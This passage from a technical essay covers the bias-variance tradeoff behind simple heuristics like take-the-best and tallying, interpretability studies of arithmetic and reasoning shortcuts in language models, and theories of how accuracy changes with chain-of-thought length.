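|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
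| 25 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The simple rule wins clearly with 10 examples and loses clearly with 100, and the two cross at 25. These numbers are invented, but they follow a general pattern. In regression, variance is roughly $\sigma^2 k/n$, where $k$ is the number of weights the method has to estimate. If the full model has $k_f$ weights, the simple rule has $k_s$ and only the simple rule is biased, they cross at about

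$$n^* = \frac{(k_f - k_s)\,\sigma^2}{\text{squared bias}}$$

With 60 weights against 10, a noise variance of 1 and a squared bias of 2, this again gives 25 examples. Doubling the noise variance or halving the squared bias raises the crossing to 50 examples. Adding cues to the full model also raises it.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found such a crossing in real data on house prices. The data covered 22 houses with ten cues each, which make 231 pairs. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after learning from 20 pairs and worse after learning from 100. However, the test pairs came from the same 22 houses as the training pairs, which made prediction easier than it would be for new houses, where the crossing might come later.

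The main thing take-the-best ignores is how the cues depend on each other. A more thorough "greedy" version recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. It fits past data better, but it predicted worse than the plain version on the German cities. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared both versions in two artificial environments. The plain version predicted better where every cue was as closely tied to the answer as possible, and the greedy version predicted better where the cues were uncorrelated and their validity dropped steeply from one to the next. In both environments, the difference came almost entirely from variance. Plain take-the-best had no bias even in the environment where it did worse, so showing that a rule matches a task's structure doesn't show that it will predict well.

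### Conditions that favour simple rules

Most of the known conditions follow from this account. In 1975, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out when equal weights do about as well as regression. The typical conditions were that the cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, that there are ten or fewer past cases per cue, and that the cues are correlated. Low predictability means more noise, and few cases per cue leave each weight poorly estimated. Correlation between cues makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

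A dominant cue especially helps take-the-best. If a linear model gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one, since 4 + 2 + 1 is less than 8 and 2 + 1 is less than 4. Take-the-best therefore makes the same choices as the linear model if it searches the cues in the same order. In the two-city example, the soccer cue was dominant at a validity of 0.9 but not at 0.8.

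Sources seem to disagree about whether correlated cues favour tallying, probably because they compare it with different methods. Einhorn and Hogarth list correlated cues as favourable to tallying. Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, write that tallying suits cues with little overlap and similar validities, while take-the-best suits overlapping cues with very different validities. Overlap makes regression's weights unstable, which helps tallying relative to regression. But it also makes tallying count the same fact twice, which take-the-best never does.

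These conditions are common. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) examined a standard collection of real classification problems. The problems were noisy, their features ranged from unrelated to almost perfectly correlated, and only a few features in each problem helped much in predicting the category. The number of past cases varies much more from one task to another, so an overseer should always check it.

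The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple rules fail against intelligent opponents, because "catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another". Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, reply that opponents are hard to predict, and that simple rules tend to do well under this kind of uncertainty. They support this with a computer tournament that set simple and complex strategies against each other in 969 environments. However, the games were drawn at random and each was played once, so no player could study another's rule and exploit it. Sterelny's objection therefore still applies where someone gains by fooling the rule, as when a spammer who knows that a filter relies on one word leaves that word out.

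An overseer can turn the conditions into questions about a task:

| Question | How to check | Answer that favours a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| How predictable is the outcome? | See how often nearly identical past cases ended differently | The cues explain half the variation or less |
| How many past cases are there per cue? | Divide the number of cases by the number of cues | Ten or fewer |
| Do the cues overlap? | Measure their correlations in past cases | Strong overlap favours take-the-best |
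| Does one cue outweigh the others? | Count how often the other cues together correctly overrule it | Rarely |
| Does anyone gain by fooling the rule? | Ask who supplies the inputs and what they want | Nobody |

Suppose a company wants a model to say which of two suppliers is more likely to deliver late. It has 12 facts about each of 60 suppliers, or five suppliers per fact. Suppliers with similar records often perform differently. Order backlog predicts delays much better than any other fact, and several of the other facts all measure company size. These conditions favour take-the-best. But if suppliers report their own backlogs, they have a reason to understate them once they learn how the company chooses.

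The overseer can use the answers to form an expectation, but they can't replace a test. The overseer can fit a simple rule and a fuller method to part of the records and compare how well they do on the rest. It is best to repeat this at several sample sizes, because the method that does better on a small sample may do worse on a large one. A company with 60 suppliers today may have 600 in a few years, and a rule that worked well for 60 may by then be costing it money.

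### Stronger statistical rivals

Early critics objected that regression was too easy to beat. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) compared take-the-best with a small neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that judge a new pair by its similarity to stored ones. They again used the 83 German cities. Take-the-best was ahead when the methods were trained on few pairs, and almost level with the others when they were trained on most of them. Chater and colleagues concluded that the task did not distinguish well between methods and gave no strong reason to think people use take-the-best.

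Henry Brighton replied that they had scored each method on every pair, including those it had trained on, which rewards a flexible method for remembering answers. When Brighton scored the methods only on unseen data, take-the-best beat all of these rivals on the city task at every sample size. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, by Brighton and Gigerenzer, shows similar results for house prices, mammal lifespans and the biodiversity of Galápagos islands, where take-the-best was ahead for most, if not all, sample sizes.

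Brighton's correction is sound, but none of these four data sets has more than 83 objects, which puts them in the range where variance matters most. Brighton and Gigerenzer call it "statistically obvious" that take-the-best will do poorly in some environments and against some competitors. The evidence therefore supports a claim about small samples and is of little use for judging a task with a million past cases.

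### Whether the middle beats both extremes

Parpart and colleagues make a deeper objection, which is that regression and the heuristics are both extremes and the best method lies between them. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ as follows:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \Big\{ \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \theta\,\lVert w \rVert^2 \Big\}$$

Here $y$ holds the outcomes of past comparisons and $Xw$ holds the predictions the weights would have made. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises large weights. When $\theta = 0$, this is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, a larger $\theta$ is a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero, so it takes more data to move them away from zero.

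This version also fixes in advance whether each cue counts for or against an option. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. A choice between two options depends only on these ratios, so in the limit the method just counts cues, which is tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses only the information about overlap between cues, becomes take-the-best as its prior gets stronger.

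Parpart and colleagues ran these models on the same 20 data sets, and a prior of intermediate strength did best on every one. They conclude that discarding information is never the best policy. They argue that heuristics beat ordinary regression because regression fits small samples too closely, and that a method that used all the information but fit the sample less closely would beat both. They also found that ordinary regression did better than tallying when both were given the direction of each cue in advance. Part of tallying's earlier advantage must therefore have come from regression estimating some of those directions incorrectly.

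A less-is-more effect is therefore an advantage over a particular competing method, and it doesn't prove that the discarded information was worthless. The practical case for heuristics holds up better, because take-the-best and tallying don't require anyone to choose the strength of a prior. Parpart and colleagues found the best strengths by comparing accuracy on the test pairs across a range of them, but a forecaster has to choose before the outcomes are known, and a small sample is a poor guide. Parpart and colleagues also accept that the intermediate methods may be too hard for a brain to compute, in which case heuristics could be efficient approximations to them.

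An overseer comparing a shortcut with a full procedure should therefore include a statistical method that limits overfitting, such as ridge regression. If the shortcut beats only a full procedure that overfits, the right response may be to improve the full procedure.

### The difficulty of choosing the right heuristic

A different objection is that finding a rule to suit the environment may be harder than the problem the rule is meant to simplify. Even take-the-best requires some preparation. The 83 German cities make 3,403 pairs, so computing the validities of nine cues takes 3,403 × 9 = 30,627 checks. Searching for the best possible order would take far more work, since nine cues can be arranged in 362,880 orders and 18 cues in about 6.4 quadrillion.

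*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) argues that this problem is general. The adaptive toolbox is Gigerenzer's name for the collection of heuristics from which people are supposed to choose. The paper argues that a process of adaptation that guaranteed even a minimally good toolbox would need an astronomical amount of computation. Its proofs use NP-hardness, a property of problems that no known method solves quickly in all large cases. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that explaining the toolbox as a product of evolution only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution.

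The objection is strong against the idea that people can be counted on to have the right heuristic for each environment. Todd and Gigerenzer admit that how people recognise their environment and pick a suitable rule "remains an open question". It has less force against an overseer, who doesn't need the best of all possible rules. Take-the-best itself avoids the search through all the orders by ranking cues on their separate validities. An overseer can also write down a few candidate rules and test them. With $m$ rules and $n$ independent test cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that every measured accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, as long as

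$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

About 1,200 cases are enough to test ten rules with a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence. That takes 12,000 checks, which a computer can do easily. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 140 cases.

This calculation doesn't guarantee that any of the ten rules is good. It also holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test cases, so the overseer has to test again if the environment changes. A company with 60 suppliers doesn't have 1,200 cases, so it must either accept a wider margin or rely more on the conditions in the table.

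### What carries over to language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simple rules and statistical methods applied to tables of data. But the division of error into bias, variance and noise applies to any system that learns from a sample and predicts something uncertain, as language models often do. People ask them to predict which applicant will do well in a job, which patient will return to hospital or what grades a student will get. On such tasks, relying on one or two strong cues may be the right strategy, and using a chain of thought to weigh fifteen weak ones may make the answer worse.

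The sample size is harder to define. A model has read a huge amount of text, but only some of it bears on a given question. Suppose a user describes 12 past projects, with 15 facts about each, and asks which of two new projects will finish late. If the model has to work out from the prompt how much each fact matters, it has fewer projects than facts to weigh, and a simple rule is likely to do better. If it has already learned from thousands of similar projects which facts matter, it is more like one of Parpart and colleagues' intermediate methods, which use all the information with a sensible prior. Ignoring facts would then make it less accurate. The overseer can test which case applies by asking the same questions with only the most predictive fact and with all 15, then checking both sets of answers against what happened.

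Arithmetic and deduction are different because their answers contain no noise. The product of 47 and 36 is always 1,692. Long multiplication has no weights to estimate from a sample, so it has zero bias and zero variance when carried out correctly. A shortcut can't improve on that accuracy, and it can't produce a less-is-more effect by avoiding overfitting. It may still be useful because it takes less computation, as the last-digit rule does, or because it gives a fallible solver fewer chances to make a mistake. In chess, Simon's example, nobody can compute the best move, so players can only choose among heuristics.

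Many real requests mix the two kinds of task, and the overseer has to judge the parts separately. A doctor might ask a model which of two drugs is more likely to help a patient, and then what dose to give at 0.15 milligrams per kilogram. The choice of drug is an uncertain prediction, perhaps based on few comparable patients, and a single strong cue could be the best guide. The dose is a calculation, and for a 62-kilogram patient it comes to 9.3 milligrams. A model that saves a few tokens by answering 10, because that is a common dose, gets it wrong.

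## Finding out which rule the model is using

A model that always answers "10 milligrams" can look as if it calculates doses. At 0.15 milligrams per kilogram, 10 is correct to the nearest milligram for every patient who weighs between 64 and 69 kilograms. An overseer who tested the model only on such patients would record perfect accuracy and have no warning that it will also tell a 40-kilogram patient, who needs 6 milligrams, to take 10. The overseer has to know the rule before judging it, because the rule determines how the model answers untested inputs. The overseer can identify the rule in two ways, by studying the model's answers and by examining its internal activity.

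### Testing where two rules disagree

The behavioural method starts with a guess. The overseer describes a candidate shortcut precisely enough to compute its answers, finds inputs on which the shortcut and the full procedure disagree, and gives those inputs to the model. A random test is a poor substitute. If the two rules disagree on a share $d$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random questions include no disagreement at all is

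$$(1-d)^n$$

If two rules give different answers on 1% of questions, a random test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of including none of those questions, and a test of 300 still has a 5% chance. An overseer who knows where the rules differ may need only a few questions to tell which one the model is using.

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes or removes the feature that the shortcut would rely on and checks whether the answer still holds. A tester can also write inputs that set two cues against each other. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) uses sentences in which grammar conflicts with plausibility. In the title's phrase, the cat does the chasing, but anyone relying on what usually happens would say the dog does. In a harder sentence, the grammar implied that a teacher read a mailman his rights. Gemini replied that nobody in the sentence did so. Claude worked through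 the structure and answered correctly in 601 tokens, while DeepSeek needed 3,498 to reach the correct answer. An overseer therefore can't assume that a shortcut found in one model is present in another.

### Subtraction treated like addition

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, used this method on chains of sums such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. They suspected that models skip the variables and combine the numbers in order, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which gives the right value of c. This shortcut fails when a statement subtracts a variable. If the middle statement is b = 3 − a, then b is −5 and c is −1, but a model that treats 3 − a like a − 3 still gets 9.

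They trained GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, from scratch on problems with one to five steps. It had to answer without writing anything down. Answers were remainders after division by 23, so guessing would be right about 4% of the time. When the training problems listed their statements in shuffled order, the model got only 43% of five-step problems right, even if the test listed the statements in the order of calculation. The number of subtracted variables made an enormous difference:

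| Subtracted variables | 3-step problems | 4-step problems | 5-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | – | – | 3% |

Each step after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so about a third of the five-step problems ($0.75^4 \approx 32\%$) had no subtracted variables. The overall figure of 43% therefore averages very good results on that third and poor results on the rest. With two or more subtracted variables, the model did no better than guessing.

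To check whether subtracting a variable is simply harder, Lin and colleagues used another GPT-2 that they had trained on problems whose statements always came in the order of calculation. Its accuracy was 100% on problems of up to five steps, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven, and varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables. This model did calculate step by step. It lost that ability completely when they prevented it from attending to anything before the current statement, and quickly recovered when it could also attend to the previous one. But it too relied on a regularity in its training, since the variable it needed always came from the previous statement.

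Training on statements in shuffled order produced the shortcut, and the model with the shortcut did about equally well whichever order the test used. Pan and colleagues therefore get the experiment backwards when they describe a collapse on shuffled statements.

Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to four larger models, which they told to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when the problems subtracted no variables to about 30% when they subtracted two. The number of steps can't explain the drop, because GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems that subtracted no variables. The result applies to answers given without a chain of thought, and these models have since been superseded.

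A model's wrong answers are better evidence of which rule it is using than a drop in accuracy where the shortcut would fail, because other faulty rules could fail there too. In the example with b = 3 − a, a model that swaps the terms should answer 9, whereas one that has lost track of the variables should give various wrong answers.

### Questions with a missing middle step

Direct links, such as the one between a novel and its author's country, tend to be stronger when the two often appear together in text. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 35,435 co-occurrences of "Twitter" and "United States of America" on Wikipedia, so a model could give the nationality of Twitter's chief executive without working out who that is. In more than two thirds of the 3,000 questions examined, each requiring two to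 four linked facts, the first and last items of the chain appeared together at least once.

The direct link and the full chain usually lead to the same answer, so the researchers looked at cases where an intermediate fact had been changed by knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to replace one stored fact. A model that has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games should answer that the Games will be in Asia. After an edit that makes France the host, a model that reasons through the host country should answer Europe, but one that directly associates the Games with Asia will still answer Asia.

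Ju and colleagues tried this on GPT-J and LLaMA-2, two models with six to seven billion parameters, and attributed about 20% of the failures after editing to such shortcuts. These failures became much less common when they disabled neurons associated with the direct links, which supports their explanation. Because most failures had other causes, a stale answer after an edit isn't enough to diagnose a shortcut.

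Researchers can also rule out direct links by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o were trained further on invented facts, then had to combine facts without writing out any steps. They failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. No text could have linked an invented fact to its consequence, so the models must have done some combining to succeed.

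Newer models do this much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon). Few texts would connect Tesla with radon, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. There is a small chance that Gemini's results are inflated, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt had to use a workaround. Even so, the shortcuts that Ju and colleagues found in 2024 don't prove that a current model skips the middle step.

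### How a model adds without an addition procedure

Researchers can use behavioural tests to eliminate a proposed rule, but to find one that nobody has thought of, they look inside the model. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and thousands of neurons, which respond to patterns in that information. The model's final activity gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

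In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Meta's Llama 3 8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so produces the answer in one step.

The researchers first used a technique called activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter. They ran a problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. Such a set of components is called a circuit.

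To check that they had found enough of the model, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity and calculated

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. $M$ is the whole model, $c$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is a model in which every component has its average activity. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and the average over the four operations was 0.96. Within the important layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for good performance.

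To find out what these neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found simple patterns. One neuron responded to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number was even, when it fell in a certain range or when the two numbers were equal. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. The researchers call this collection a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, but none performs the addition or subtraction.

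The sum 36 + 59 shows how this can work. Suppose one pattern raises the score of every answer from 90 to 99 by one point, and another does the same for every answer that ends in 5:

| Possible answer | From 90 to 99 | Ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 94 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 96 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only 95 gets both points. Each pattern fits many wrong answers, but any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The range can be inexact, because an estimate that is off by as much as 4 still leaves 95 as the nearest number ending in 5. The lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work similarly. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the paper that describes the table, one of the table's features responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

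### Tests of cause and effect

A neuron could respond to even numbers without contributing to the answer. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons that respond to one pattern and retested Llama 3 8B on problems it had previously solved. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 points on problems that matched the pattern, and by less on problems that didn't. Some accuracy remained because several patterns support each answer, and because some neurons don't respond to every problem they should.

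In a second test, the researchers picked a problem, worked out which patterns it matched and disabled only the neurons for those patterns. This hurt the model's performance much more than disabling the same number of neurons for other patterns. They could therefore predict from a problem's numbers alone which neurons the model needed to solve it, which is strong evidence that the model uses these patterns to get its answers.

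They also looked for an earlier method that the heuristics might have replaced during training. Pythia, another of the four models, has public copies saved at different stages of its training. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, the heuristics were already the main mechanism. At every stage from then on, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong matched slightly more heuristic neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a shortage of matching patterns doesn't explain the errors. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was too low, because they responded too weakly or did too little to promote it. The difference was small, and the comparison used only 50 problems of each kind.

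### Whether the same neurons handle words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the important neurons separately for each format and found a small set that all three formats shared. Disabling this set quickly ruined performance in every format, while disabling an equal number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons active in the later layers preserved most of the performance.

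Although the formats share neurons, the model's accuracy varied between them. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9% of multiplication problems written as code, 75.4% written as symbols and 65.3% written as word problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but not another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the model mostly uses the same circuit in all formats but doesn't always activate it properly.

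Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched an identical set of patterns in all three formats, although the sets overlapped substantially for most of the others.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) also supports the idea that circuits depend more on the task than on how it is written. The five models it tested, which had up to eight billion parameters, used similar circuits to calculate 2 × 1 + 3 and "two times one plus three", but different circuits when they only had to spell the expression out in words. The study traced connections between components and didn't test whether they implement heuristics, so it extends the finding about formats but not the one about a bag of heuristics.

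An overseer needs to test separately whether a model uses heuristics and how often it is wrong. A model can add correctly by combining crude patterns, and it can be reliable in one format and do poorly in another while using largely the same neurons.

### When a faulty mechanism drowns out a sound one

A model may use several rules at once. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven small models close parentheses in computer code. A line such as "print(str(str(str(123" needs four closing parentheses, and the models had to choose between tokens containing one, two, three or four. All seven models could close one or two. Most had trouble with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four.

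The ability was sometimes present. Rai and colleagues measured which token each attention head and neuron favoured and found a few components that were right across several versions of the task. In CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for programming, a single attention head was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy. Most other components were right only in narrow circumstances and promoted wrong tokens elsewhere.

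For example, suppose a sound component adds 2 points to the correct token, and eight faulty ones each add 0.3 to the same wrong token. The wrong token wins by 2.4 to 2, although each faulty component is weak. Multiplying the sound component's contribution by 1.5 gives the correct token 3 points, and it wins.

Rai and colleagues did much the same to the real models. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening 10 of the 1,200 attention heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening 20 of CodeLlama's heads barely changed its score on a general programming test, which went from 30.5% to 29.9%. Gains in arithmetic were smaller. The method raised Pythia's multiplication accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7% and Llama 3 8B's from 74.1% to 80.1%, but GPT-2 XL's addition accuracy stayed at 0%. Interference is therefore only one source of errors. The artificial parentheses problems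 may also have made the method look more effective than it would be on ordinary code.

A model can have the right procedure and still answer wrongly, or reach the right answer by a different procedure. When several mechanisms compete, the overseer needs to know which one determines the answer on which inputs.

### How each method can mislead

The main weakness of behavioural testing is that it only covers the shortcuts the tester thinks of. A model might pass every test and still use another shortcut, such as taking its answer from a hint in the prompt. It may also use different rules under different conditions. Ju and colleagues found signs that GPT-J relied less on direct associations when they asked it to write out its reasoning. A test of immediate answers may therefore identify a rule that the model doesn't use when it reasons before answering. The overseer should test the model with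 the same instructions and reasoning budget that it will have in use.

Internal studies are limited in a different way, because they are easiest to do on small models and short problems. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that split numbers into single digits, since the school method of addition works digit by digit. They also chose the pattern types themselves and looked for the circuit only in problems that the model answered correctly. A frontier model writing out a long calculation may not work like Llama 3 8B completing "226 − 68 =". Researchers only partly understand even the models they study closely. Anthropic, for example, said its method reveals only part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

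A model may also have more than one circuit that can do the same task. Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four attention heads in Pythia, and strengthening either set raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. An overseer who had found only one set might wrongly conclude that the model depended on it.

A successful repair also doesn't show what caused the failure. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) notes this limit in its own experiments, where restoring a working internal state often brought back a missing behaviour but didn't reveal a local mechanism that explained the loss. The same limit applies to Naganna and colleagues' transfers between formats, because the successful attempt had already produced the right answer and the copied activity may have carried that answer into the failed attempt.

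The two methods are more useful together. An overseer can take a possible rule from internal studies of small models and test it against the answers of the model in use, even without access to that model's neurons. If a model combines a rough estimate with a separate rule for the last digit, some of its wrong answers to 36 + 59 should be 105, which has the right last digit but is ten too high. An answer of 85 would be less informative, because a model that used the school method but failed to carry the one would also get 85.

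## Measuring how accuracy changes with the length of reasoning

A model that adds 36 and 59 with a rough estimate and a last-digit rule might do better if it wrote the sum out. So an overseer who knows which rule a model is using still has to find out whether more reasoning would improve its accuracy. The natural way is to plot accuracy against the length of the chain of thought. Accuracy often rises and then falls as the chain gets longer. But the curve is easy to misread, because length also depends on how hard the question is.

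### The rise and fall of accuracy

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with reasoning length in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. To vary the length, they put eight worked examples in the prompt, in three versions of different complexity, and drew 20 solutions per question with each version, for a total of 60. Asking for a specific number of steps works badly because models often ignore such instructions or pad their answers to comply. The researchers counted each line of a solution as a step and defined the best length as the one with the highest average accuracy.

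The best solution length, meaning the one with the highest accuracy, fell from 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 steps for the one with 72 billion. For the largest model, the longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than solutions of the best length. In a separate analysis of 100 questions, the best length was greater for questions that were harder for the model. The correlation was 0.57 for the smallest model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for four others.

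The comparison of model sizes is weaker than it looks because it used only 30 questions per model, and solutions of different lengths came from different questions. The long solutions may have come mostly from the harder questions. Choosing the best length after seeing the results also exaggerates its advantage. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, regardless of the solution's length. If its 60 solutions fall into six length groups of ten, the best group will still score about 70% on average.

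Wu and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on long sums, with a marker in the prompt that set how many additions to do in each step. The experimenters therefore chose the length, and the difficulty stayed the same. For sums with 24 additions, one model's accuracy was:

| Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 12 | 89% |
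| 24 | 68% |

Chains with too few steps also did badly, because each step had to combine too many numbers. This is good evidence that length itself can lower accuracy, at least in a small model doing addition.

### Why more steps can mean more mistakes

The explanation that Wu and colleagues offer is that a chain of thought makes each step easier but adds more steps that can go wrong. In their model, a step succeeds only if the solver poses the right sub-question and then answers it correctly. If a chain has $N$ steps, the chance of misposing any one of them is $\sigma$, and the chance of answering a well-posed one wrongly is $E(N)$, then accuracy is

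$$A(N) = \alpha\,\big[(1-\sigma)(1-E(N))\big]^N$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, set to 1 from here on. $E(N)$ falls as $N$ grows, because each step then covers less of the problem. $\sigma$ doesn't fall, because even a tiny step has to be the right one. The GPT-2 models roughly fit this assumption. Going from one addition per step to twelve changed their training loss on posing the sub-question by a factor of about three, and their loss on answering it by a factor of about ten thousand.

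An illustrative case has $\sigma = 2\%$ and $E(N) = (0.8/N)^2$:

| Steps ($N$) | Chance of answering a step wrongly | Chance that the whole chain is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 35% |
| 2 | 16% | 68% |
| 3 | 7% | 75% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 80% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 74% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 48 | 0.03% | 37% |

Up to six steps, splitting the problem further prevents more errors than it adds. Beyond six, the answers to the steps are nearly perfect, and almost all failures come from the 2% risk, at each step, of taking a wrong one. At 48 steps, that risk alone reduces the chance of success to $0.98^{48} \approx 38\%$.

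An approximation shows what determines the best length. Write $c$ for the 0.8. When the error rates are small,

$$\ln A(N) \approx -\sigma N - \frac{c^2}{N}, \qquad N^* \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{\sigma}}$$

which gives 5.7 steps here. Halving $c$ to 0.4, as if the model could do twice as much in one step, halves the best length. The best whole number is then 3, with 89% accuracy. This is the pattern that Wu and colleagues report for larger models.

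The formula also implies that some improvements increase the best length. If $c$ stays at 0.8 and the risk of misposing a step falls from 2% to 0.5%, the best length rises from 6 steps to 11, and accuracy again reaches 89%. Wu and colleagues saw almost no difference in that risk between their smallest and largest GPT-2 models, which had five and nine layers, so the improvement there came from larger steps. A reasoning model that has learned to check its work may be different. The theory treats every error as fatal and doesn't separately model noticing a mistake and going back, but if a model caught half of its misposed steps, the best length in the example would rise from 6 to 8. An overseer therefore can't assume that a newer model needs less reasoning than the one it replaces.

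### A theory based on the number of possible answers

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach a similar curve by another route. They treat answering a question as choosing among $K$ possible answers. With a fixed amount of training data, they argue, the error in choosing among $m$ options grows as $m^{2/d}$. Here $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the model's internal state, roughly the number of independent features it uses to choose the next token. A chain of $n$ steps replaces one choice among $K$ options with $n$ choices among $K^{1/n}$ options each, so the total error is proportional to

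$$n\,K^{2/(dn)}$$

The error is smallest at $n^* = (2/d)\ln K$ steps. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and $d$ is 2. In arbitrary units, the error is 1,000 for a direct answer, 30 for three steps, 19 for seven steps and 38 for thirty. The first few steps remove most of the error, and taking too many adds comparatively little.

The theory predicts, consistent with Wu and colleagues, that more capable models do best with shorter chains, because their internal states capture more features and $d$ is larger. But in the theory, the best length depends only on the number of possible answers and the intrinsic dimension, not on difficulty as such.

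That claim is hard to reconcile with the results of Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*. They used ten tasks that a solver can do by keeping track of a state. For example, a solver can work out whether 00110 has an even or odd number of 1s by reading one digit at a time and tracking whether the count so far is even or odd, which takes five steps and has two states. They varied the number of steps and the number of states separately, and found the reasoning length at which each model was most accurate. Averaged over 11 models, that length had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. Some of their tasks, such as checking whether a string of brackets is valid, have only two possible answers however long the string is. Nadgir and colleagues' formula gives the same very short chain for all of these strings, unless the intermediate results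 also count as answers.

Lee and colleagues didn't set the length of each answer, so their evidence is correlational. However, questions with the same numbers of steps and states should be about equally hard, so comparing them removes much of the distortion from difficulty. When the researchers kept only answers close to the predicted best length, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 94.3% to 97.0%. Other models gained between 0 and 3.8 percentage points.

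Nadgir and colleagues tested their theory on real models by varying the instructions to get longer or shorter reasoning. Error was lowest at intermediate lengths on two sets of mathematics problems. For the AIME, an American competition, they first had to split the problems into four groups, and they chose the split that gave the clearest signal. The hardest group still had no clear best length. Nadgir and colleagues accept that these experiments don't definitively prove that a best length exists.

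### Single answers and the most common answer

Accuracy can fall as reasoning gets longer because the model settles on a wrong answer more often, or because its answers vary more even though the right one is still the most common. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) separates these causes by sampling 16 or 64 answers per problem and recording how often a single answer is right and how often the most common answer is right.

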